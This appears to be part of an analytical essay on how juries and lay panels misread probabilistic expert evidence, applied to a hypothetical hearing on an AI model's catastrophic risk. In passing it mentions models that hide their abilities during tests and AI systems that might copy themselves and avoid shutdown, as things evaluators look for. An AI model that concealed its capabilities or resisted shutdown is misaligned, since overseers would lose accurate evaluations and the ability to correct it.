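This may explain why Goodman found almost no sign of the prosecutor's fallacy. She told her students what percentage of the population had the blood type, which resembles the version that rarely misled people in the robbery experiment, and only 1.6% gave the answer the fallacy would produce. But about a third could not work out how many of the city's 100,000 residents had the blood type, and 73% chose the wrong answer when she asked them to express the chance of a match as odds. She then tested 223 people on jury duty with an arson case and again found many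 errors on questions about the probabilities, but no evidence of the fallacy.

People are worse at spotting these mistakes when someone argues for them. The 73 students who advised the detective read an argument for each fallacy. The defence argument seemed correct to 68.5% of them and the prosecution argument to 29%, and only 22% saw that both were wrong. The order also affected their estimates, which after both arguments averaged 29% among students who read the prosecution argument first and 20% among those who read the defence argument first. Lawyers on either side may use either argument. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence attorneys have used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence.

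Both mistakes could easily occur in an AI hearing. Suppose every dangerous model fails a certain test, and so do 2% of harmless ones. A witness might say that a model that fails is 98% likely to be dangerous. The developer might reply that many harmless models fail too, so the result means nothing. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a failure raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 34%, far from either claim.

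### A tiny chance of coincidence and a larger chance of error

DNA evidence allows experts to quote much smaller probabilities. Suppose that an innocent person has one chance in a billion of sharing the criminal's DNA profile, but that the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one case out of 100, perhaps because someone mixes up the samples. Either event would produce a false match, so the probabilities add up:

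0.000000001 + 0.01 = 0.010000001, or 1.0000001%.

The one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidence adds almost nothing to the total chance of a false match, and the chance of a coincidence and a laboratory error happening together is too small to matter. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100, not a billion. It would still be about 100 if the coincidence were a thousand times less likely, and only a more reliable laboratory could raise it.

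Overlooking laboratory error can change a verdict. Suppose a false match has a one in a billion chance of arising by coincidence and a one in 100 chance of arising from a laboratory error, and the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 1,000. A juror who considers only coincidence would use a likelihood ratio of a billion, which raises the odds to a million to one. Including laboratory error reduces the ratio to about 100, which raises the odds only to 1 to 10, so the defendant is probably innocent. Multiplying the two probabilities would be an even worse mistake, because the result, one in 100 billion, would be correct only if a false match required both a coincidence and a laboratory error.

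Schklar and Diamond (1999), in *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, studied how mock jurors deal with these two kinds of error. According to Hans, they found that jurors' existing beliefs about laboratory mistakes and deliberate tampering affected how much weight they gave to a reported match. Some of what looks like underuse may therefore be reasonable suspicion. In the robbery experiment, for example, a student who thought that hair analysts wrongly report a match about one time in five would have been right to multiply the odds by only about five. When researchers include jurors' suspicions of error and framing in the calculation, the weight that jurors give to DNA evidence can be close to what Bayes' rule requires, although they still give shoeprints too little weight.

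For an AI model, the equivalent of a laboratory error is a test that misses a dangerous ability. If an expert's one-in-a-million estimate assumes that the model lacks that ability, the chance that the test missed it may matter far more than the estimate itself.

### When weak support counts against a claim

People who underuse evidence still change their minds in the right direction, but in the weak-evidence effect, they treat evidence that slightly supports a claim as evidence against it. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments in which undergraduates and people recruited online read a forensic expert's opinion that expressed a likelihood ratio in either words or numbers. When the expert described the support for guilt as weak, participants tended to treat it as a reason to think the defendant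 innocent.

By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1 should raise the probability of guilt. A ratio of 4, for instance, should raise it from 30% to 63%. Hans cites research as evidence that numbers help jurors distinguish weak cases from strong ones better than verbal descriptions do.

A more charitable explanation is that jurors assume the prosecution has presented its best evidence, and infer that if the best is weak, the defendant is probably innocent. Drawing that conclusion from the lack of stronger evidence can be sensible, but it makes less sense when the witness is a neutral tester who reports every result. If such a tester tells an AI panel that there is "limited evidence" that a model hides its abilities during tests, the panellists should become slightly more worried, but some may be reassured instead.

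### Jurors who have to decide on a forecast

In the experiments so far, jurors had to decide who had committed a crime. The AI panel has to judge a future harm, and its experts state the probability of that harm directly. The closest legal parallel is a civil commitment hearing for a sexual offender. Twenty American states and the federal government have laws that allow them to confine some offenders indefinitely after their prison sentences end. One condition is that the offender is likely to commit another sexual offence, and many states let a jury decide whether he is.

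If these jurors release a man who attacks someone, everybody will know that they were wrong, but nobody will find out if they confine a man who would never have offended again. The AI panel faces the same imbalance, because refusing permission for a safe model would also leave no evidence of the mistake.

*How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 153 real jurors in Texas immediately after their verdicts. State law did not define "likely". The researchers asked whether an offender with a 1% chance of committing a new sex crime was likely to do so, then repeated the question with higher figures.

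| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called it "likely" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% |
| 15% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% |

An earlier study of sexual offenders released from Texas prisons found that prosecutors charged 3.2% with a new sexual offence within about five years. More than half of the jurors therefore considered a risk "likely" even when it was well below that of the average released offender.

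The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. The figures always appeared in ascending order, so a juror who called a 1% chance "likely" had to say the same of every higher figure to be consistent, and starting so low may have encouraged low thresholds. All 14 hearings had also ended in commitment, so jurors may have answered partly to justify their decision. Jurors who had heard that the man's score on a standard risk scale was fairly low would have had more reason to say that a small risk was enough, and 74% of them called a 1% chance "likely", compared with 31% of those who had heard a high score.

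Jurors who called a 1% chance "likely" were clearly misusing the word, but they may have been judging whether the man was too dangerous to release. Knighton and colleagues suggest that jurors consider the severity of the harm as well as its probability. In the decision rule for the AI hearing, a 1% threshold means that the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit. For these jurors, it would mean confining 99 men who would not reoffend to stop one who would. Some people would defend that choice and others would find it appalling, even if they agreed on every probability.

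Lawmakers and judges are no more consistent than the jurors. Iowa defines "likely" as more likely than not. California's courts require a "serious and well-founded risk", which may be below 50%, and Massachusetts' highest court has refused to give "likely" a number. People in criminal trials also apply their own thresholds. Of the 53 students in Goodman's murder case who voted to convict, 44 put the chance of guilt below 90%, although she had given them the standard explanation of reasonable doubt. An AI law that required a panel to decide whether a catastrophe was "likely" would risk the same confusion. It would be safer to ask the panellists how probable they think a catastrophe is and, separately, what the highest probability they would accept is.

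### Choosing first and judging the evidence afterwards

If jurors have already made up their minds, an expert's estimate may have little influence on them. *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013) tested this with 362 American adults. Participants read about a man who was about to finish a prison sentence for molesting his daughter and stepdaughter. Some also read a psychologist's assessment, which rated his risk as low or high. The rating came from a statistical scale, the psychologist's own judgement, or both.

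Without a risk assessment, 89% voted to commit the man. When the scale and the psychologist both indicated a low risk, 59% still did so, although the instructions required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The assessments therefore had some effect, but it was uneven. When the scale indicated a low risk and the psychologist called it high, the share rose from 59% to 85%. When the scale indicated a high risk and the psychologist called it low, the share was 88%, which was not reliably different from the 92% who voted to commit when both indicated a high risk. In both disagreements, the psychologist gave no reasons and had considered exactly the same facts that the scale used.

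The participants also rated the assessment for qualities such as accuracy and scientific merit. Those who had voted to commit the man rated it higher when it indicated a high risk than when it indicated a low one, even though the method was the same. Scurich and Krauss attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people accept or reject information according to whether it supports the conclusion they want. People who had voted for release did not show this pattern, but that comparison included only about 40 of them.

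Motivated reasoning is a plausible explanation, but participants may instead be following Bayes' rule. Someone with strong grounds for thinking a man is dangerous has reason to doubt a method that rates him "low risk", just as someone on a hot day has reason to doubt a thermometer that reads freezing. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could ask participants to rate the method before revealing its result. A panel reviewing an AI model could likewise decide how much it trusts an evaluation before learning whether the model passed.

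### How the size of the harm affects judgements of fact

In an American civil trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is liable and, if so, how much the defendant must pay. The severity of the plaintiff's injuries normally matters only to the payment, but Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes an experiment in which mock jurors also used it to decide liability. She also cites research showing that people generally hold someone more responsible for an accident when the injuries are worse.

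The character of the person who caused the harm can have a similar effect. Hans describes an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke about a young driver who caused an accident while speeding home. Participants blamed him more when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although the accident was identical.

For an AI panel, the corresponding mistake would be to think that a catastrophe is more probable because it would kill more people. The tolerable-risk threshold should already account for the number of deaths, so a panellist who also lets it raise the probability counts it twice. The trial experiments are only indirect evidence of this mistake, because their participants were assigning blame for harm that had already happened. Research on forecasts offers more direct evidence. Knighton and colleagues cite a finding that people take the same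 verbal label, such as "unlikely", to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe. An expert who tells a panel that human extinction is "unlikely" may therefore lead the panel to assume a higher probability than the expert intended.

### Judging without a base rate

Civil commitment experts can count how many released offenders were charged again. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, so an AI panel has no agreed starting probability to update with Bayes' rule. Suppose the three experts in the invented hearing learn of a new test result and agree that it is eight times as likely if the model will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

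| Expert's estimate before the result | Correct estimate after it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 67% |

All three experts have updated correctly, but they still disagree greatly. The result matters most for the middle expert, whose estimate has crossed the 2% threshold from the earlier example. Experiments on how jurors use evidence cannot show which expert's starting estimate was right.

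Researchers can still check whether a panellist has changed their estimate enough by dividing the panellist's odds after the test result by their odds before it. The answer should be eight, the test's likelihood ratio, whatever the starting odds were. For a test of one specific ability, developers could estimate this ratio by running the test on some models that have the ability and some that do not. They cannot do this for catastrophe itself, because they have no models that are known to have caused one.

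It is also hard to predict whether a real panel would overestimate or underestimate the risk. Thompson and Schumann's students started from a moderate probability, received strong evidence and gave final estimates that were too low. But Thompson and Schumann also cite many studies in which people neglect base rates. When a danger is very rare, this mistake leads people to overestimate it, as with the flagged model in the earlier example. A panel could make both mistakes in one hearing, and the two would not necessarily cancel out.

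The panel could treat each expert's estimate as evidence and ask how much more likely the expert would be to say "20%" if the danger were real than if it were not. This is the estimate's likelihood ratio. An expert who says "20%" about every new model provides almost no information about this one. A track record would help the panel estimate the likelihood ratio, but no expert has a track record for AI catastrophes, so panellists would have to judge the experts in other ways.

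## How do lay people decide which expert to believe?

A panellist who cannot check an expert's reasoning can still learn something about the expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked when that is enough to decide whom to believe. He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no reliable opinion on the question, and must decide without time to become an expert. The novice can consider five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. A panel assessing AI risks could look for all five, but it would learn less from some of them than a patient choosing between two doctors would.

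### Arguments, credentials and track records

Experts' arguments consist largely of claims that only another expert can check. A panellist can't judge, for instance, whether a test would expose a model that was hiding an ability. But anyone can notice when one expert raises this problem and the other never answers it. Goldman considers a run of unanswered rebuttals a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that the expert making them knows more. He trusts quick, fluent answers less, because a well-coached witness can give them.

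In a debate about whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe, each side can raise some objections whether or not the model is dangerous. Pessimists can say that the model may be hiding something, and optimists that no such catastrophe has ever happened. If an objection applies equally to every model, a lay panel learns nothing about the model in question when the other side fails to rebut it.

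Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, since a university gives degrees to people who have mastered what its staff consider fundamental. Credentials are most useful when a question falls within one discipline, but questions about AI catastrophe span several. Judging whether a terrorist could use a model to make a virus, for example, requires knowledge of both machine learning and virology, and a doctorate in one doesn't show that someone understands the other.

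Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because lay people may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone can evaluate it now, but people there will be able to check it that day by looking up. Someone who gets many such predictions right must know something that others don't.

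A record of correctly predicting "no catastrophe this year" does little to distinguish one expert from another, because nearly everybody has the same record. Past forecasts on questions that have since been settled, such as when a model would first pass a particular examination, would be more useful. But they would test only an expert's understanding of what models can do, not the ability to judge whether safeguards will hold or whether anyone will attempt an attack. Goldman notes that jurors have no chance to look up witnesses' records, but a panel with a few weeks and some staff could do so.

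### Ten experts with one argument

If nine experts side with the pessimist and one with the optimist, it seems obvious that the panel should lean towards the nine. Goldman shows that this depends on how they came to agree. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is the ratio for X's opinion alone, multiplied by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false).

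If Y believes whatever expert X believes, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose a panellist gives a model a 1% chance of having some dangerous ability, which is odds of 1 to 99. An expert then warns that the model has it. Experts like her are twice as likely to give this warning when the ability is there as when it isn't, so the odds become 2 to 99. Nine more experts repeat the warning. If all ten worked separately from different evidence, each warning doubles the odds, and together they multiply the original odds by 2^10 = 1,024.

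Now suppose the other nine have simply read the first expert's paper and found it convincing. They are careful readers but share her assumptions, so each would endorse her conclusion 90% of the time if it were right and 85% of the time if it were wrong. Each endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, and all nine together multiply them by about 1.7.

| Who gives the warning | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 1% |
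|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 | 2.0% |
| Ten experts who rely on one argument | 3.3 | 3.3% |
| Two experts with separate evidence | 4 | 3.9% |
| Ten experts with separate evidence | 1,024 | 91% |

The panellist should give more weight to two experts with separate evidence than to ten who share an argument. Similarly, Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on the opinions of a few leaders than the scientists do.

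The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts formed their views may assume they formed them independently. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. That seems right for AI, where many experts read the same few reports. In the invented hearing, all three experts work from the same test results, so a fault in the tests would mislead all of them. A panel could test this dependence by asking each expert what they would conclude if their shared argument turned out to be wrong.

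In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, arguing that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be informative in at least one way. If several capable engineers examine a biologist's past work and then decide to trust her on biology, their trust is evidence of her competence, even though they have no separate evidence about the virus. The panel should then count their trust as an appraisal of the biologist and not count it again as nine more opinions about the model.

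### Experts who speak against their own interests

Financial interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied, because a financial interest can also distort an honest judgement.

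In an AI hearing, almost every qualified witness would have some stake in the answer. A developer's employees gain if the panel approves the model. Researchers who study catastrophic risk may find it easier to raise money if the risk looks large, and a professor who has dismissed the subject as science fiction for ten years has a reputation to protect. Goldman warns that an entire field may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to attract funding, in which case agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it appears. When both sides have something to gain, a novice can use their interests to choose between them only if one side's stake is clearly larger.

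An expert's stake in the outcome can make their testimony more valuable when they speak against their own interest. Suppose a developer's own scientist would warn the panel 20% of the time if the model were dangerous and only 1% of the time if it were safe. For an outside researcher who is quick to see danger, suppose the rates are 90% and 45%. With these invented rates, a panellist who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous should raise that estimate to about 17% after a warning from the scientist, but only to about 2% after one from the researcher.

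| Witness | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's scientist | 17% | 0.8% |
| Outside researcher | 2% | 0.2% |

The scientist rarely warns about safe models, so her warning is 20 times as likely when a model is unsafe as when it is safe (a likelihood ratio of 20). Her reassurance is almost no evidence that a model is safe, because she would probably give it whether or not it was safe. With the researcher, the panel should pay more attention to a reassurance than to a warning.

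This is a weaker reason than it looks to listen to AI developers who warn about AI, because a general warning hurts a company less than it seems to. Evan Hubinger's high estimate of the extinction risk, for example, comes from inside Anthropic. Such warnings can make the product sound powerful, help to recruit people who care about safety, and support rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. They may still be sincere, and Hubinger's may well be. But if a company's staff would say the same thing before every release, the panel learns little about this model from it, as with the expert who always says "20%". An engineer who tells the panel that her employer should not release this model is acting against her own interests, so her testimony deserves the weight shown in the table.

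### Would a coin do as well?

In 1998 the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued that lay judges and jurors often have no rational way to choose between scientific experts. He considered four methods and found them all inadequate (described in Dillon, 2018, *Expertise on Trial*).

Jurors lack the expertise to assess the science directly. They could watch for general failures of reasoning, such as self-contradiction, but few experts make mistakes obvious enough for an outsider to spot. An expert's demeanour has no particular connection with the truth. To judge by credentials, jurors need to know which ones count, and learning that from experts means first knowing which experts to ask. Opposing witnesses also often have equally good credentials. Brewer concluded that a layperson who faces sincere experts with similar credentials will do no better on average than by tossing a coin.

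Brewer thought such a verdict was illegitimate even when it happened to be correct. A court that flipped a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its decisions. He wanted people with both scientific training and legal authority to decide. Dillon objects that no judge could be trained in every science that comes before a court, and would put scientists on the court's staff instead. A body that dealt only with AI could at least partly avoid the problem Dillon raises, but under Brewer's remedy it would no longer be a lay panel.

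Brewer's conclusion has limits. He accepts that credentials are a rational guide when one expert's are clearly better, and none of the four methods involves track records or the independence of experts who agree. Goldman finds most of his limited hope in those two kinds of evidence. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, agrees that no single criterion can settle every conflict between experts, but thinks it was a mistake to look for one, because different kinds of testimony are reliable for different reasons. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical. It accepts that novices have little chance of settling the issue themselves, but also doubts Goldman's alternative of assessing the experts' reliability.

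In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that courts ask jurors whether the scientific community believes a drug causes a disease, instead of asking whether it does. Lay people are more likely to answer that question correctly, and for many drugs the answer would be enough. For AI catastrophe, the correct answer may be that the community has no settled belief, so the panel would still have to decide which experts to believe. Even if the experts agreed, the panel would need to check whether they were all relying on the same argument.

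Comparing the choice between experts to a coin toss seems too pessimistic when only one witness owns shares in the developer, or when only one has a record of accurate forecasts. The comparison is close to fair for the hypothetical hearing, where no such difference separates the three experts. A panel that tried to pick the right expert there would mostly be guessing, and might do better not to pick one at all.

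### What jurors go by

Mock jurors rely most on credentials when they have the most trouble following the testimony. Dillon cites an experiment by Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) in which highly complex evidence led mock jurors to base their beliefs on the opposing experts' credentials. Judges tell jurors to consider an expert's qualifications, so the mock jurors were not necessarily being lazy. But testimony about AI models is likely to be very complex, so a panel hearing it may rely especially heavily on credentials, even though they guarantee unusually little in this field.

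Complex testimony can also make jurors more responsive to irrelevant traits, such as the expert's gender. In an experiment on a price-fixing case described in The Jury Expert, a publication about jury research, mock jurors who heard complex testimony awarded the plaintiff more money if the expert was a man. According to Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, mock jurors appeared to use a forensic scientist's experience to judge how sound his findings were. Experience is relevant, but it doesn't show that an expert's methods are reliable.

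Jurors prefer moderately confident experts to very confident ones, according to a 2009 study by Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster. *(Not So) Expert Testimony* (Hiley, 2023) reports this finding and explains that very confident experts can seem arrogant or likely to overstate their conclusions. That suspicion is reasonable, especially about someone who claims to be certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But witnesses can learn to look moderately confident. Hiley, a jury consultant, advises lawyers to rehearse their experts so that they can project confidence at trial. Jurors can infer very little from an expert's manner when it has been rehearsed.

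Payment lowers an expert's credibility with lay people. Jurors may see a well-paid witness as a "hired gun" who sells opinions, and Hiley writes that this impression is stronger when the expert always testifies for the same side or when the opposing lawyer brings up the hourly rate. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) examined the effects of pay, frequent court appearances and credentials, and found that jurors rely more on such cues when the evidence is complex. A fee does give an expert a financial interest, but in an AI hearing it would often be a minor one. A panellist who disapproves of an academic's fee of $500 an hour may overlook the larger interest of the developer's scientist, who charges nothing but owns shares worth millions.

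Hiley also advises lawyers to choose experts with first-hand knowledge of the case, because jurors find a doctor more credible if she has examined the plaintiff. The people with the most first-hand knowledge of a new AI model usually work for the company that built it. A panel that judged credibility this way would favour the witnesses with the largest stake in the model's approval.

### Which flaws people notice

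Ideally, panellists would judge the research itself, and to a limited extent they can. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave people eligible for jury service a simulated sexual harassment case. The plaintiff's expert described a study in which men looked at either sexualized or ordinary advertisements before a woman interviewed them. The researchers wrote one sound version of the study and three flawed ones. In the first flawed version, every man saw the sexualized advertisements, so there was no control group. In the second, a different woman interviewed each group, a confound that made it impossible to tell whether the advertisements or the interviewer had caused any difference. In the third, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected the results.

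Only the missing control group lowered people's ratings of the evidence and the expert. None of the flaws made a reliable difference to verdicts.

*I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) found the same pattern among 223 people who read about a child abuse trial. The expert in that trial had studied whether misleading questions distort children's memories. The table shows the participants' average ratings of the evidence and results from an earlier experiment in which judges considered similar flaws in a harassment case.

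| Version of the study | Jurors' rating of the evidence (1 to 7) | Judges who would admit the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.85 | 17% |
| No control group | 3.77 | 11% |
| Confound | 4.28 | 17% |
| Interviewer knew the expected result | 4.32 | 24% |

The judges' decisions did not reliably depend on the flaws, so lay people were not obviously worse than the professionals. The lay people had also paid attention to what they read. When McAuliff and Duckworth asked about the design, 86% of those who read the confounded version described it correctly, and 90% of those who read the last version knew that the interviewer had been told what to expect. They noticed these facts without seeing why they mattered. Still, these two flaws may have had some effect. Each lowered the average rating by about half as much as the missing control group did, and the experiment was only large enough to be reasonably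 sure of detecting a medium-sized effect.

All three flaws could occur in an AI evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that only 10% of volunteers with access to its model could write a workable plan for making a toxin. Panellists would probably ask how many could do it without the model. They might not object if the volunteers with the model had less time than those without it, or if the people grading the plans knew which result their employer wanted.

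Lay people also seem to overlook more recent signs of good research. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed online participants short legal cases with summaries of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Lay participants trusted a finding more when the study had about 1,000 participants than when it had about 10. They did not trust it more when the researchers had registered their plans in advance, or when it came from a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies. People with doctorates did trust replications and meta-analyses more. But the features that raised trust in the research did not change either group's judgements of guilt. The cases were brief and participants did not discuss them, so this may not hold for a real hearing, but it suggests that a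 panel could recognize good evidence and then not use it.

Pointing out the flaws in weak evidence helps lay people decide which expert to believe. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had 192 students, in 32 juries of six, listen to a trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals. One expert presented a well-designed study of rats, and the other presented a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. The researchers gave the two experts similar credentials and fees, and switched which side had the better study, so students could not use any of these cues to identify it. All the students heard lawyers attack both experts over their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer explain what was wrong with the weaker study.

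Before they deliberated, neither half of the students rated the better expert clearly more credible than the worse one. After deliberation, the students who had heard only the personal attacks gave the better expert 4.76 out of 6 and the worse one 4.36. Those who had also heard about the flaws gave them 5.07 and 3.52. Explaining the flaws had made students more sceptical of the worse expert without turning them against experts in general.

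Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better study. Juries were more likely to reach that verdict when the jurors who already favoured it spent a larger share of their comments on the experts' credentials and fees, and a smaller share on the research. Such comments helped the jurors who had worked out which study was better to persuade the rest, even though no one could have identified the better study from credentials or fees.

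## What do lay people do when experts' probabilities differ widely?

When experts put the risk at 0.01%, 1% and 20%, as in the invented hearing, a panel that cannot tell who is right could settle on a figure somewhere in between, or it could conclude that people who disagree by a factor of 2,000 know nothing useful. Real experts' estimates are also very far apart.

### How far apart the experts are

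*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. In May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median answers.

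| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Two experts who put the risk at 2% and 10% may therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about which kind is coming.

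The definition of the harm matters even more. The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The Illinois law sets its threshold at a similar number of deaths. An expert could honestly tell a panel that the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is over 50% or only a few per cent, depending on how "catastrophe" is defined.

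Another group of experts seems more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists considered 24 types of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, and some, such as inequality, build up gradually, so the real combined chance should be lower. But people who rate risks one at a time may never check the combined chance their answers imply.

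The largest survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, covers 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Within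 each group, however, worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply.

### Debate barely narrowed the gap

Experts may still disagree widely after hearing each other's arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent several months forecasting, debating in teams and trying to persuade one another. The two groups hardly moved towards each other. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

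The relative gap was larger over shorter periods. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.01%, while the AI specialists gave it 0.35%. The groups were closer on catastrophe from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the superforecasters put it at 9%.

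A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, looked for the source of the disagreement by bringing together 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Together they searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to a top crux to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

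Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and extraordinary claims need strong evidence, while the concerned group expected very capable AI to arrive sooner and to be hard to control. When the organizers asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were close, at 30% and 40%. One more round of testing is unlikely to resolve disagreement among a lay panel's experts.

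Past accuracy hasn't settled the disagreement either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 2022 forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but neither was reliably more accurate across all the questions. The most accurate forecasters also disagreed about the long-term risk.

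### Ellsberg's urns

Since the experts may never agree, a panellist has to act without knowing the probability. Economists call this ambiguity, and the standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each either red or black, in an unknown proportion. When drawing a red ball wins $100, most people choose to draw from the first urn. Most also choose it when the prize is for a black ball.

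No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn for red seems to believe that fewer than 50 balls in the second are red. Preferring the first urn for black as well implies that fewer than 50 are black, but the two colours must add up to 100. People are avoiding the missing information itself, and to do so they give up something they would keep if they thought only about their chance of winning.

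In a 2015 review, *Ambiguity Attitudes*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen concluded that people tend to dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses but often prefer it when a loss is fairly likely. An AI catastrophe is unlikely by most estimates, so most lay people would probably treat a disputed 1% risk as worse than an agreed 1% risk.

That would be an error if the panel had to vote now without learning more, because the chance of harm would be the same. It makes more sense if the panel can wait, because more research may show that a disputed risk is really 0.01% or really 20%, whereas it will not change the odds of drawing red from an urn known to be half red. Ambiguity is then a good reason to ask for another test, if the test could change the decision.

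### Leaning towards the worse figure

In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), the economist Kip Viscusi gave participants two different estimates of the same environmental risk and worked out how much weight they put on each. They put more weight on the higher one. A panellist who did this with the estimates of 1% and 20%, giving the higher figure two thirds of the weight, would arrive at 13.7% instead of the 10.5% that equal weights produce.

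*Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (1991), an earlier survey of 646 people by Viscusi, Magat and Huber, found that perceived risk also rose when the more alarming information came last, even if the order carried no information. These effects were modest for the typical person, but some people reacted very strongly. On a panel of a dozen, one or two people who react that strongly could matter more than the average reaction.

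Leaning towards the higher figure can be reasonable if, for example, a panellist knows that the lower one came from a company with something to sell or from an expert with a record of missing dangers. The severity of the harm is not a good reason, because it should affect the threshold for acting rather than the probability estimate. These experiments used estimates much closer together than 0.01% and 20%. With a gap that wide, some people might dismiss the more pessimistic expert as a crank instead of leaning towards the higher figure.

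### Vague agreement and precise contradiction

In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred sources that agreed on something vague to sources that were precise but contradicted each other. An example of vague agreement would be two experts who both say that a risk is between 0.01% and 20%, whereas they would contradict each other if one said 0.01% and the other said 20%. People also considered the conflicting sources less credible. The strength of the preference depended on how Smithson framed the choice.

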